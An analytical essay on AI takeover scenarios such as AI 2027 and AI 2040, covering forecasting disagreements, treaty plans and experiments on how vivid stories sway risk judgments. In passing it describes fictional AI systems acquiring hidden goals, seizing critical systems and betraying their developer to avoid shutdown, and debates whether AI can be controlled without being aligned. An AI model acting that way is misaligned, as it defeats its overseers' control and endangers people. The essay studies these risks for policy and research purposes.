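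The essay lists 11 points of agreement. Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They think AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. On policy, they agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI systems shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should test advanced models, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

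Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about how strong AGI could come about. They think developers can't build it in a laboratory because it would need real-world feedback, which limits the pace. *AI 2027* forecasts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. The two sides also interpret benchmarks differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whatever the scores, while *AI 2027* treats some tests of AI research ability as important evidence of how close automation is.

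The most important remaining disagreement about takeover is whether AI can be controlled without being aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* agrees that such controls can work on weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

The two sides therefore begin to disagree at an identifiable point in *AI 2027*, around the time Agent-3 and Agent-4 take over OpenBrain's research. The story helps locate the disagreement, but it didn't give the workshop a question that would soon settle it. If both sides expect much the same events until 2029, what happens before then probably won't show which side is right.

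One of their shared forecasts was that in early 2029, AI would still "not be able to independently discover new science". The mathematical results of 2026, including the hundreds that Christiano pointed to in November, have already proved it wrong.

Both sides made this forecast, so its failure counts against both. It may still count more against one, because two people can agree that something probably won't happen and differ greatly in how unlikely they think it is. Suppose one side had given AI a 40 percent chance of discovering new science by then, and the other 5 percent. Both would have predicted no discovery, but the discovery would favor the first side by eight to one. The joint essay gives no such figures, but it does say that the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely" with its picture of 2029, which suggests that the results should have surprised them less.

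Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that a breakthrough like this shouldn't make people more skeptical of their view, because they expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly. The skeptics in the 2023 study similarly gave no value to the question about novel math problems. For people who hold this view, evidence about how fast AI spreads through the economy would be more informative than another proof.

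The two sides disagree about what the cruxes are. Scott Alexander regards AI self-improvement as a crux and was surprised that "AI as Normal Technology" barely mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they left it out because better technical design can't remove the obstacles outside the AI system. But in a passage that Asterisk quotes, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. By the institute's measure, the question of self-improvement therefore has some value of information for them too.

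### Whether details help or distract

A story commits its writer to particular steps, so critics can say which one they reject. For example, a critic of AI 2027 might argue that Agent-4 can't make research 50 times faster because its experiments need chips. Others can investigate that claim more easily than the general objection that takeover is "far-fetched".

Others object that readers attack whichever parts of a story they happen to know about. An expert on Chinese espionage might show that the theft of Agent-2 couldn't happen in February 2027, and others might then treat the whole story as refuted. Christiano gave this as one reason people write so few such stories.

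Some objections to a scenario concern points that affect the risk, and others concern incidental details. The value of information gives a way to tell them apart: critics can ask how much their estimate of the risk would change if they changed their mind about the disputed detail. If the robot factories in *AI 2027* took five years to reach a million robots a month instead of one, many readers would probably keep almost the same estimate of the long-run risk, so that detail is incidental. If a chip shortage kept AI from ever more than doubling the pace of research, there would be no Agent-4 in 2027, and many would considerably lower their estimate for the next few years. An objection is much more useful when the critic states how much their estimate would change.

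Some disagreements have no single crux, however good the story is. Suppose a story has ten necessary steps. One reader gives each step a 0.9 chance, given that the earlier steps have happened, and another gives each a 0.7 chance. Their probabilities for the whole story are about 35 percent and 3 percent, a twelvefold difference, although they don't differ much on any one step. If the second reader were asked which step they reject, their answer would be arbitrary.

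The 2023 skeptics seem to have been partly in this position. They tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many stages and assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which would make every step in a fast takeover somewhat less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their dispute with *AI 2027* as one between worldviews, in which assumptions, vocabulary and readings of the evidence support one another. They warn that mixing the two worldviews may lead to an inconsistent position. Sarma and colleagues also find that better information doesn't always reduce disagreement, since people with similar training who work at the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

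### Asking critics to write their own scenario

Kokotajlo has sometimes answered critics by asking them to write their own scenario, which started an argument online. His defenders replied that detailed accounts of the future are scarce, and that the person who has done the most to supply them has the best right to ask others for some. They compared him to someone who redecorates a neglected common room and then hears complaints from people who never helped. An opponent answered that someone allergic to the new potted plants can fairly object without redecorating the room themselves. Others pointed out that a critic can challenge one part of a story in detail without predicting everything else, and that people who expect to be asked for a scenario may stop commenting.

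Nobody in the argument had evidence on whether these requests lead to more scenarios or to less criticism. The requests can also be unfair to critics with a narrow objection. If a critic shows that a necessary step is impossible, the story fails even if the critic doesn't know what will happen instead.

The request is more reasonable for someone who claims to know roughly how the future will go, since others could then look for weak steps in their written version too. Narayanan and Kapoor do make claims about the future, but they decline the request on principle. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025. Asked about 2035 or 2045, they reply that this kind of forecasting only makes sense within the other side's worldview. They think human choices could lead to radically different futures, and that trying to see much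 further ahead is like trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

Their answer is fair on dates and plots. But they also say that controlling AI won't be very hard, and they could defend that claim against a particular case, such as Agent-4 inside OpenBrain, without predicting what 2045 will look like. Cappelen and colleagues make a similarly modest demand of skeptics, asking which of four broad survival stories they believe.

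The two teams have also looked for a way to settle their disagreement without a second story. In their joint essay, they say they are developing measurements that could show early which of the two futures is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor separately plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to have large real-world effects. Any of these measurements would be a crux only if each side said beforehand how far a given result would move its estimate.

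## Using scenarios to test plans and policies

Kokotajlo asks people who reject his forecasts to write a scenario of their own, and his organization, the AI Futures Project, makes a similar request of people who propose AI policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and seeing where the writing gets difficult. Scenario scrutiny tests a single plan, whereas the scenario planning of Kahn and Wack explores many possible futures.

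### Weaknesses that a story can expose

Some proposals turn out to have almost no detail. Many people would welcome the democratic, multinational development of AGI, but a supporter who tries to write the story may realize that they have never thought about who would build the AGI or how countries would make decisions.

Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. For example, a government might plan to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI because workers displaced by earlier machines eventually found new jobs. In a story where AI can do all knowledge work, office workers move into manual jobs, and the writer has to decide how long those jobs will last once automated researchers start working on robots.

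Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI without explaining what comes next. Gwern, who wrote the Clippy story, asks what the United States would do with a lead of about a year. It might sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a license, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

Plans can also depend on someone ignoring their own interests. Two countries that were racing before they signed a treaty will probably look for ways to cheat, so a story about the treaty should show the cheating or explain why it doesn't happen. One commenter objected that national leaders often act on ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always follow their interests, but wants the writer to explain why when they don't.

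### Liability and verification

A scenario can show that a sensible policy misses the main problem. Suppose that in *AI 2027*, Congress had passed a law in 2026 making AI companies pay for the harm their models cause, even if they took reasonable care. OpenBrain must later decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It risks losing control if it continues and losing its lead to DeepCent if it stops. The law may have kept some risky products off the market, but it does little to change this decision, because Agent-4 is used only inside the company, where it can't harm customers, and no court could hear a claim after a takeover.

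Supporters of liability could reply that they worry more about criminals misusing AI, and that in such a scenario the courts would survive and the threat of lawsuits would make companies more careful. They could also say that liability is only one part of a larger set of policies. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. It suggests that supporters look for a scenario in which their policy changes the outcome, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their usual expectations about the future to reach it. The result of the test therefore depends heavily on the scenario. In Critch's production web, for example, lawsuits fail because of how antitrust law defines harm, so a better law might help a great deal.

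The AI Futures Project's experience is stronger evidence that the method can be useful. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could code better than any human. They then realized that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. So they added an earlier crash program to the story to develop it. This also changed which policies they thought governments should pursue now. The discovery doesn't depend on the story's dates or characters, since any such treaty would need the technology, and someone has to start building it years ahead.

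If nobody can write a plausible story in which a plan solves the hard problems, that counts against the plan, though the writers may lack imagination. But a plausible story of success shows only that the plan could work in one possible future. The AI Futures Project compares such a story to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with a bid. A client can reasonably reject a firm for not having a blueprint, but a blueprint alone isn't enough reason to hire a firm.

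### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) applied the test to their own recommendations in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists the deal's four principles: governments prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, AI developers publish their research, several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, and, if the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the computing power they have added since signing it.

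Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the two governments could enforce a deal without trusting each other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Sales records and electricity use help them find existing ones. The team estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of the chips, which would go to licensed data centers that the other country can audit. A secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the deal must achieve its purpose before then. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

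The AI Futures Project recommends adopting Plan A and predicts what would follow if it were adopted. According to Alexander, the story assumes that America makes only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interests and may try to thwart it. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors gave Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. The team estimates that the deal has about a 48 percent chance of breaking down or being badly weakened in its first decade, which is about how long the plan needs it to last.

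The story contrasts Plan A with four other paths the United States could take. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | Spends its lead over rivals on safety research |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts down development altogether |

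The team sympathizes with Plan S but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander divides the plans into those that seek a global pause and those for a world where the race continues, and argues that people should prepare for the second kind in case the first fails.

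Readers can compare Plan A with the four alternatives, but the comparison is uneven. Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth. Critics therefore have more details to attack in Plan A, but its supporters wrote the descriptions of the alternatives.

### Objections to the deal with China

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the agreement doesn't say how the United States and China would settle a dispute. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives in. Treaties usually include a procedure to avoid this. 1a3orn thinks that without one, neither country would agree to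 let its main rival cripple its economy.

Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. He may be right about how the deal would work once both countries signed it, but he doesn't address the worry that they wouldn't sign.

The team expects China to agree because it is losing the race. 1a3orn doubts that China thinks it is losing, since it leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and America's lead in AI is only about eight months. Kokotajlo answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both countries have to want the same deal at the same time. As Friedman points out, Plan A attracts China with access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject.

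In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that if the deal failed, an intelligence explosion would be much faster, because the deal holds back software while the world keeps building chips. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times (5²) as fast, so what would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times (5⁴) as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

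The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". America puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where the other side can easily destroy them. Davidson argues that the incentives differ from those of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power holds back from attacking because its rival would retaliate. Under Plan A, if America cheated, China would have to attack the American data centers even though it would then lose its own, along with most of both countries' factories and robots. China might prefer to join the race. Davidson leans toward limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, partly because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade anyone to destroy them.

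The importance of this objection depends on the risk without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one is hardly worse. If the risk would otherwise be 10 percent, a failed deal could be much more dangerous than no deal. The team itself thinks the deal is almost as likely as not to fail or be seriously impaired. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A overall. He could make such a precise objection because the team had published figures for the growth of computing power.

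Other critics worry that monitoring the data centers would let governments read most of what people ask AI to do. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work with much more privacy.

Friedman also objects to the test itself, because the story assumes the political change that Plan A needs. The president quickly brings companies, Congress and the courts into line, although American presidents rarely have that much power. Readers can use the story to test what might follow from a deal, but not whether America would make one, because the writers decided in advance that America would choose well.

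Séb Krier, who has worked for the UK government, complained that such stories blur description, prediction and recommendation, and that a writer can easily design one to favor a particular outcome. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team said it wished it had separated these better. It disagreed that the story was easy to design, because ideas its members liked often turned out to conflict with other parts of the plan.

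### Testing a policy against several futures

Governments often test a policy against several contrasting scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, presents five for British officials. They combine six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, whether it is secure and controllable, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

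The office developed its method for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. It took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the office added job displacement as a separate uncertainty, scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, and rewrote the stories.

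| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs | Control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Worse than people at key mental tasks | Losses mostly in junior roles | Some surprises, limited harm |
| Open Frontier | Worse than people at key mental tasks | Considerable losses | Serious incidents and widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Can do most remote work | Some losses, many new jobs | Mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | Can do most remote work | Many office workers displaced | Generally safe |
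| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Widespread losses | Hidden goals and control of critical systems |

The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy to each and see how it performs. For example, a retraining program might do well in Augmented Growth, which has many new jobs to train for, and badly in Transformation Economy. The AI Futures Project rejected retraining after considering only a future in which AI can do nearly every job.

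Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built a similar set of scenarios at the Centre for Future Generations, a European research organization. They started with 25 factors and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. They discarded those they found implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an all-out arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not see enough at stake. They then grouped the rest. *The future of AI* presents the five resulting scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff and each have two endings.

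Neither organization says how likely its scenarios are, and readers can't work this out by counting them. The Centre for Future Generations left out a future with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A policy that works in four of the five scenarios doesn't necessarily have an 80 percent chance of working.

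Sets of scenarios also give up detail to cover more futures. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, AI systems that picked up hidden goals in training control critical systems, but the scenario doesn't follow step by step how they gained that control. An official can learn that a policy would fail in such a world, but not when someone could still have stopped the AI systems from gaining control. The Centre for Future Generations tells its stories year by year, but deliberately omits most effects on daily life and particular industries. The AI Futures Project found the gap in its treaty because it had to put events in order, and a list of conditions in 2030 might not have revealed that gap.

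### Adding players who respond

A writer who makes every side's decisions can easily let a favored plan succeed. In a tabletop exercise, different people play each side, and the person playing China has no reason to help the American player. The AI Futures Project finds that its exercises therefore produce stories in which people roughly follow their own interests, and it drew on these exercises for both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Players may also think of moves a single writer would miss.

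The results still depend on who plays and on the starting situation the organizers choose. Each game also follows only one path, and anyone playing a superintelligence is limited to human intelligence.

Exercises are better suited to studying human decisions, including some that *AI 2040* takes for granted. Organizers could assign the roles of the American president, Congress and the AI companies to different players and see whether they agree to the deal. They could also test Davidson's objection by telling the Chinese player that America has cheated and asking whether to destroy both countries' data centers. Players wouldn't suffer the economic damage, so they would probably be more willing to do this than real leaders. If many players still refused, that would be good evidence that the threat isn't credible.

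## How vivid stories change readers' judgments of risk

A story that helps its authors find a gap in a plan can still mislead readers about how likely its events are. Psychologists have studied several ways this could happen, mostly with forecasts about elections, wars and sports. These would affect readers differently, and a remedy for one may make another worse, but critics of takeover stories often treat them as one problem.

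### Four effects on readers

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible under the multiplication rule. A reader of *AI 2027* would commit it by judging a takeover that follows the theft of Agent-2 to be more likely than a takeover happening at all.

The simulation heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge an event to be more likely if they can easily imagine it. A reader who relied on it would raise their estimate of the probability of takeover by any route, even if they thought the story's spies and committee were invented.

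Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or picture one meets. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) made it famous, along with other mental shortcuts. In the paper's best-known demonstration of anchoring, people watched a wheel land on a number and said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below it. They then guessed the percentage. The median guess was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. A reader who anchors on a story's date for AGI would move their own date toward it, so someone who expected AGI in 2060 would bring their date forward, and someone who expected it within months would push theirs back. A reader who anchors on the story's path to takeover would pay too little attention to other paths.

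Readers can also become so absorbed in a story that they stop looking for mistakes in it. If this happens, the most absorbed readers should change their minds the most, even if they read on the first page that the story is fiction.

### Adding a cause to a forecast

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

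Students at the University of British Columbia made the same kind of error. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, then anchor on that fairly high probability when they estimate the chance of both.

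Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Another group of students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. On average, they ranked "killed one of his employees" lower than other students ranked a version that added a motive, which was to stop the employee from talking to the police. Takeover stories supply many motives. For example, Agent-4's wish to avoid being shut down may make its betrayal of OpenBrain seem more likely than a betrayal for any reason.

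In the Istanbul experiment, each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded some analysts of a danger that the others had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate could have been the less accurate one. But people also make the error when they see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. Another group got a question in which the heart attack and the age belonged to different men, so nothing connected the two facts, and only 29 percent made the mistake.

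Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could help stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason they gave is that people find it easier to believe that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps than that it will fail in one of many individually unlikely ways. Sable's plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could fail because of a suspicious accountant, a broken machine or many other small accidents. Each sounds far-fetched as a way to save the world, so a reader may underestimate the chance that at least one of them happens.

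### Imagining that something has happened

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a leading college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome, but this made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

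Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that doing so made them more confident that it was true. He argues that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits the evidence, and that this changes what information they look for and leads them to neglect the alternatives. If he is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true can raise their confidence in it.

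This should affect writers more than readers, because writers assume the plot is true for months rather than an hour. Kokotajlo's rule of taking each year as given before writing the next helps consistency, but it also makes the writer keep treating guesses as facts. The AI Futures Project concedes that people may overestimate the probability of a scenario they have written in detail. They may also become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. Something outweighed this effect on Kokotajlo's dates, at least, since his median moved later during the writing of *AI 2027*.

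### Exercises with many scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years, found a different problem when he had some of them work through several scenarios at once. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The probabilities the experts first gave for the basic outcomes added up to 1. They then judged a larger set of more detailed outcomes, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, and these probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

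Tetlock's "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, did worst, giving probabilities that added up to 2.09 on average. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, more readily dismissed odd possibilities. When the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, they didn't return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Econlib (2006) adds that the exercises, which also covered Japan's economy, led people to raise their probabilities for events that never happened, and that foxes who specialized in the topic were the most susceptible. If this carries over to AI, open-minded readers who know the subject well may need the most protection from this effect.

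Tetlock's result is a more direct warning to someone who reads ten takeover stories, gives each a few percent and adds up the probabilities than to someone who reads only one. Nobody asks the reader of a single story to put a probability on every branch.

Studies of scenario planning in business suggest that scenarios can change experts' judgments without making them more confident overall. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments in which experts judged long-term investments. Using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' overall confidence, but they came to favor an investment more if it proved useful in the scenario they had worked with, and less if it didn't.

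A takeover story may change readers' opinions of a policy more than their estimates of the risk. Two readers could agree on how likely a takeover is, but the one who has just read *AI 2027* might consider liability laws less useful, because they would do little to stop Agent-4, the AI in that story, while the one who has read about companies harming their customers might consider them more useful.

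### Experiments with material about AI

The closest test of whether a predicted AI date anchors readers' judgments found little effect. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. They randomly assigned people to read different predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest being 2026. Most people didn't change their minds about when automation would affect them or what the government should do. Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn" in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Their texts were short and about jobs, so a long story about takeover might work differently.

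Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing a scenario. He randomly gave AI experts one of four short readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which he chose as a vivid near-future scenario. The others were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. The experts became slightly more worried, but Field couldn't show that any of the readings had a real effect. One participant dismissed their reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the later questions, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

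Members of the public responded more strongly to a set of alarming articles. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed their views about people losing control of AI, the question closest to takeover.

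*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger change at a Harvard book event. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then responded to questions and counterarguments. The 89 people who completed surveys before and after raised their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Even if the event did change their minds, good arguments could have been the reason.

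*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a project led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI danger, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but those about one identifiable victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. Readers found the stories about one victim more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference. The study measured concern, though, and people can become more worried about a danger without thinking it more likely.

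### How to test a takeover story

None of these experiments used *AI 2027* or another full takeover story. A new experiment could do so by randomly assigning people who don't know *AI 2027* to four groups. The first would read a shortened version of its race ending, and the second would read the same text with every date moved eight years later. The third would read an essay with the same arguments and evidence but no characters, plot or dates, and the fourth would read an unrelated story of equal length. The experimenters would tell the first two groups that the year in their story was picked at random and so isn't evidence of when AGI will arrive.

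Everyone would estimate the chance of a takeover by 2100 and say when they expected AGI, both before and after reading. In the second survey, a random half would also estimate the chance of a takeover through the route the story describes. The organizers would plant a few contradictions in the takeover stories and ask readers to report any they noticed. A last survey a month later would show whether any changes in their answers persisted.

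| Effect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Story readers give the story's route a higher chance than similar readers give takeover by any route |
| Ease of imagining | Readers of both takeover stories raise their estimates more than readers of the essay |
| Anchoring on a date | Readers of the later version expect AGI later |
| Absorption | The most absorbed readers change their minds most and notice the fewest contradictions |

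The essay matters to the design because *AI 2027* contains real arguments, and a reader persuaded by a good argument isn't biased. The absorption result would be the hardest to interpret, since people who already fear AI may enjoy the story more. To deal with this, the organizers could ask a random half of the story readers to look for weak steps as they read, which should make them less absorbed.

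*The As-If Machine* (2026) offers a useful model in two experiments on science funding and satellite security. Some participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about themselves with an AI tool. Others read a story by an expert or used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Each experiment aimed for 300 people per group, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly small effect. The personalized stories made distant policy risks feel closer.

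### The year in *AI 2027*'s title

*AI 2027* is named for its authors' most likely year for AGI, but readers can easily mistake that year for their median forecasts, which are later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 16 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 24 percent, and the median is the end of 2029.

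The team knew about the problem from the start. Alexander's announcement in Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and said the team had kept 2027 partly because it would be annoying to change. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note about this to the top of *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings".

The note is evidence that readers misunderstood what the authors believed. This differs from anchoring, in which the year would affect what readers themselves believe. A reader could correctly report that the authors' medians were later and still move their own estimate earlier because 2027 was the first figure they saw. Another could think the authors were certain about 2027 and dismiss them for it. Nobody has measured how often either happens, and Menon and Zhang's result is a reason to doubt that a date alone changes many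 minds. Still, a title without a year could have avoided the misunderstanding without weakening the argument, though it would have made the story somewhat less memorable.

In February 2026, financial markets reacted to an economic scenario about AI from the research firm Citrini, according to news reports. The reaction is a poor parallel for how takeover stories affect readers, because investors may sell when they expect others to sell, whether or not they believe the story, and other news moves prices on the same day. Even if the scenario caused the whole reaction, this wouldn't show whether investors had anchored on it or had learned of a risk they had overlooked.

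### Whether a story can correct a bias

The opposite argument is that people take abstract dangers too lightly because such dangers are hard to imagine, so a vivid story may bring their estimates closer to the truth. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) notes that people tend to round small probabilities down to zero. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies had warnings that someone might use aircraft as weapons, but didn't act on them because the plot seemed highly unlikely. An official inquiry later called this a "failure of imagination".

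Extinction may be especially hard to take seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists several obstacles, including people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any comparable experience. In its test of messages with 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. People could respond this way even if they estimated the risk correctly.

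A story that raises readers' estimates can make them more or less accurate, depending on where they start. Suppose a story multiplies every reader's odds of takeover by 3.4, roughly the effect of mentioning Poland in the Istanbul study. A skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.12 percent to about 0.4 percent, and a worried reader's from 20 percent to about 46 percent. If the true risk were 10 percent, the skeptic would still be much too low, and the worried reader would be much further off than before the story. Takeover stories probably attract more worried readers than skeptics. The people at the Harvard event, for example, had an average estimate of about 50 percent before Soares spoke.

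Fear can also make people ignore probability. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty, and connect it to the war in Iraq. They also cite a finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for a surprise attack encouraged planners to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

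Another worry is that exotic AI stories will crowd out more ordinary dangers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides some reassuring evidence that people remain concerned about AI's present harms after reading dramatic warnings. Its three experiments had more than 10,000 participants, according to DIZH, a digitalization program of Zurich's universities. But after reading about Clippy, people could still worry about present harms and neglect other routes to takeover, such as the production web.

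### Ways to limit the effects

The easiest remedy is to write down an estimate before reading. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, had participants judge possible transportation investments two to six days before a workshop, when they hadn't yet seen its four scenarios. The purpose was to measure the scenarios' effect, but readers could do the same for themselves. Someone whose estimate of the chance of takeover rises from 5 to 15 percent after reading *AI 2027* can then ask which fact or argument justified the change. If they can't name one, they should probably go back most of the way toward 5 percent. One drawback is that people may anchor on their first number and resist good arguments.

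Reading several scenarios should help keep people from anchoring on one path, and the AI Futures Project gives this as a reason to write many. But Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers often fix on one scenario even when they have several, and the experts Tetlock studied became less accurate after considering many possibilities. The set should also include stories in which AI development goes well or stalls, because takeover stories alone, even with different plots, would make takeover easier to imagine without doing the same for the alternatives.

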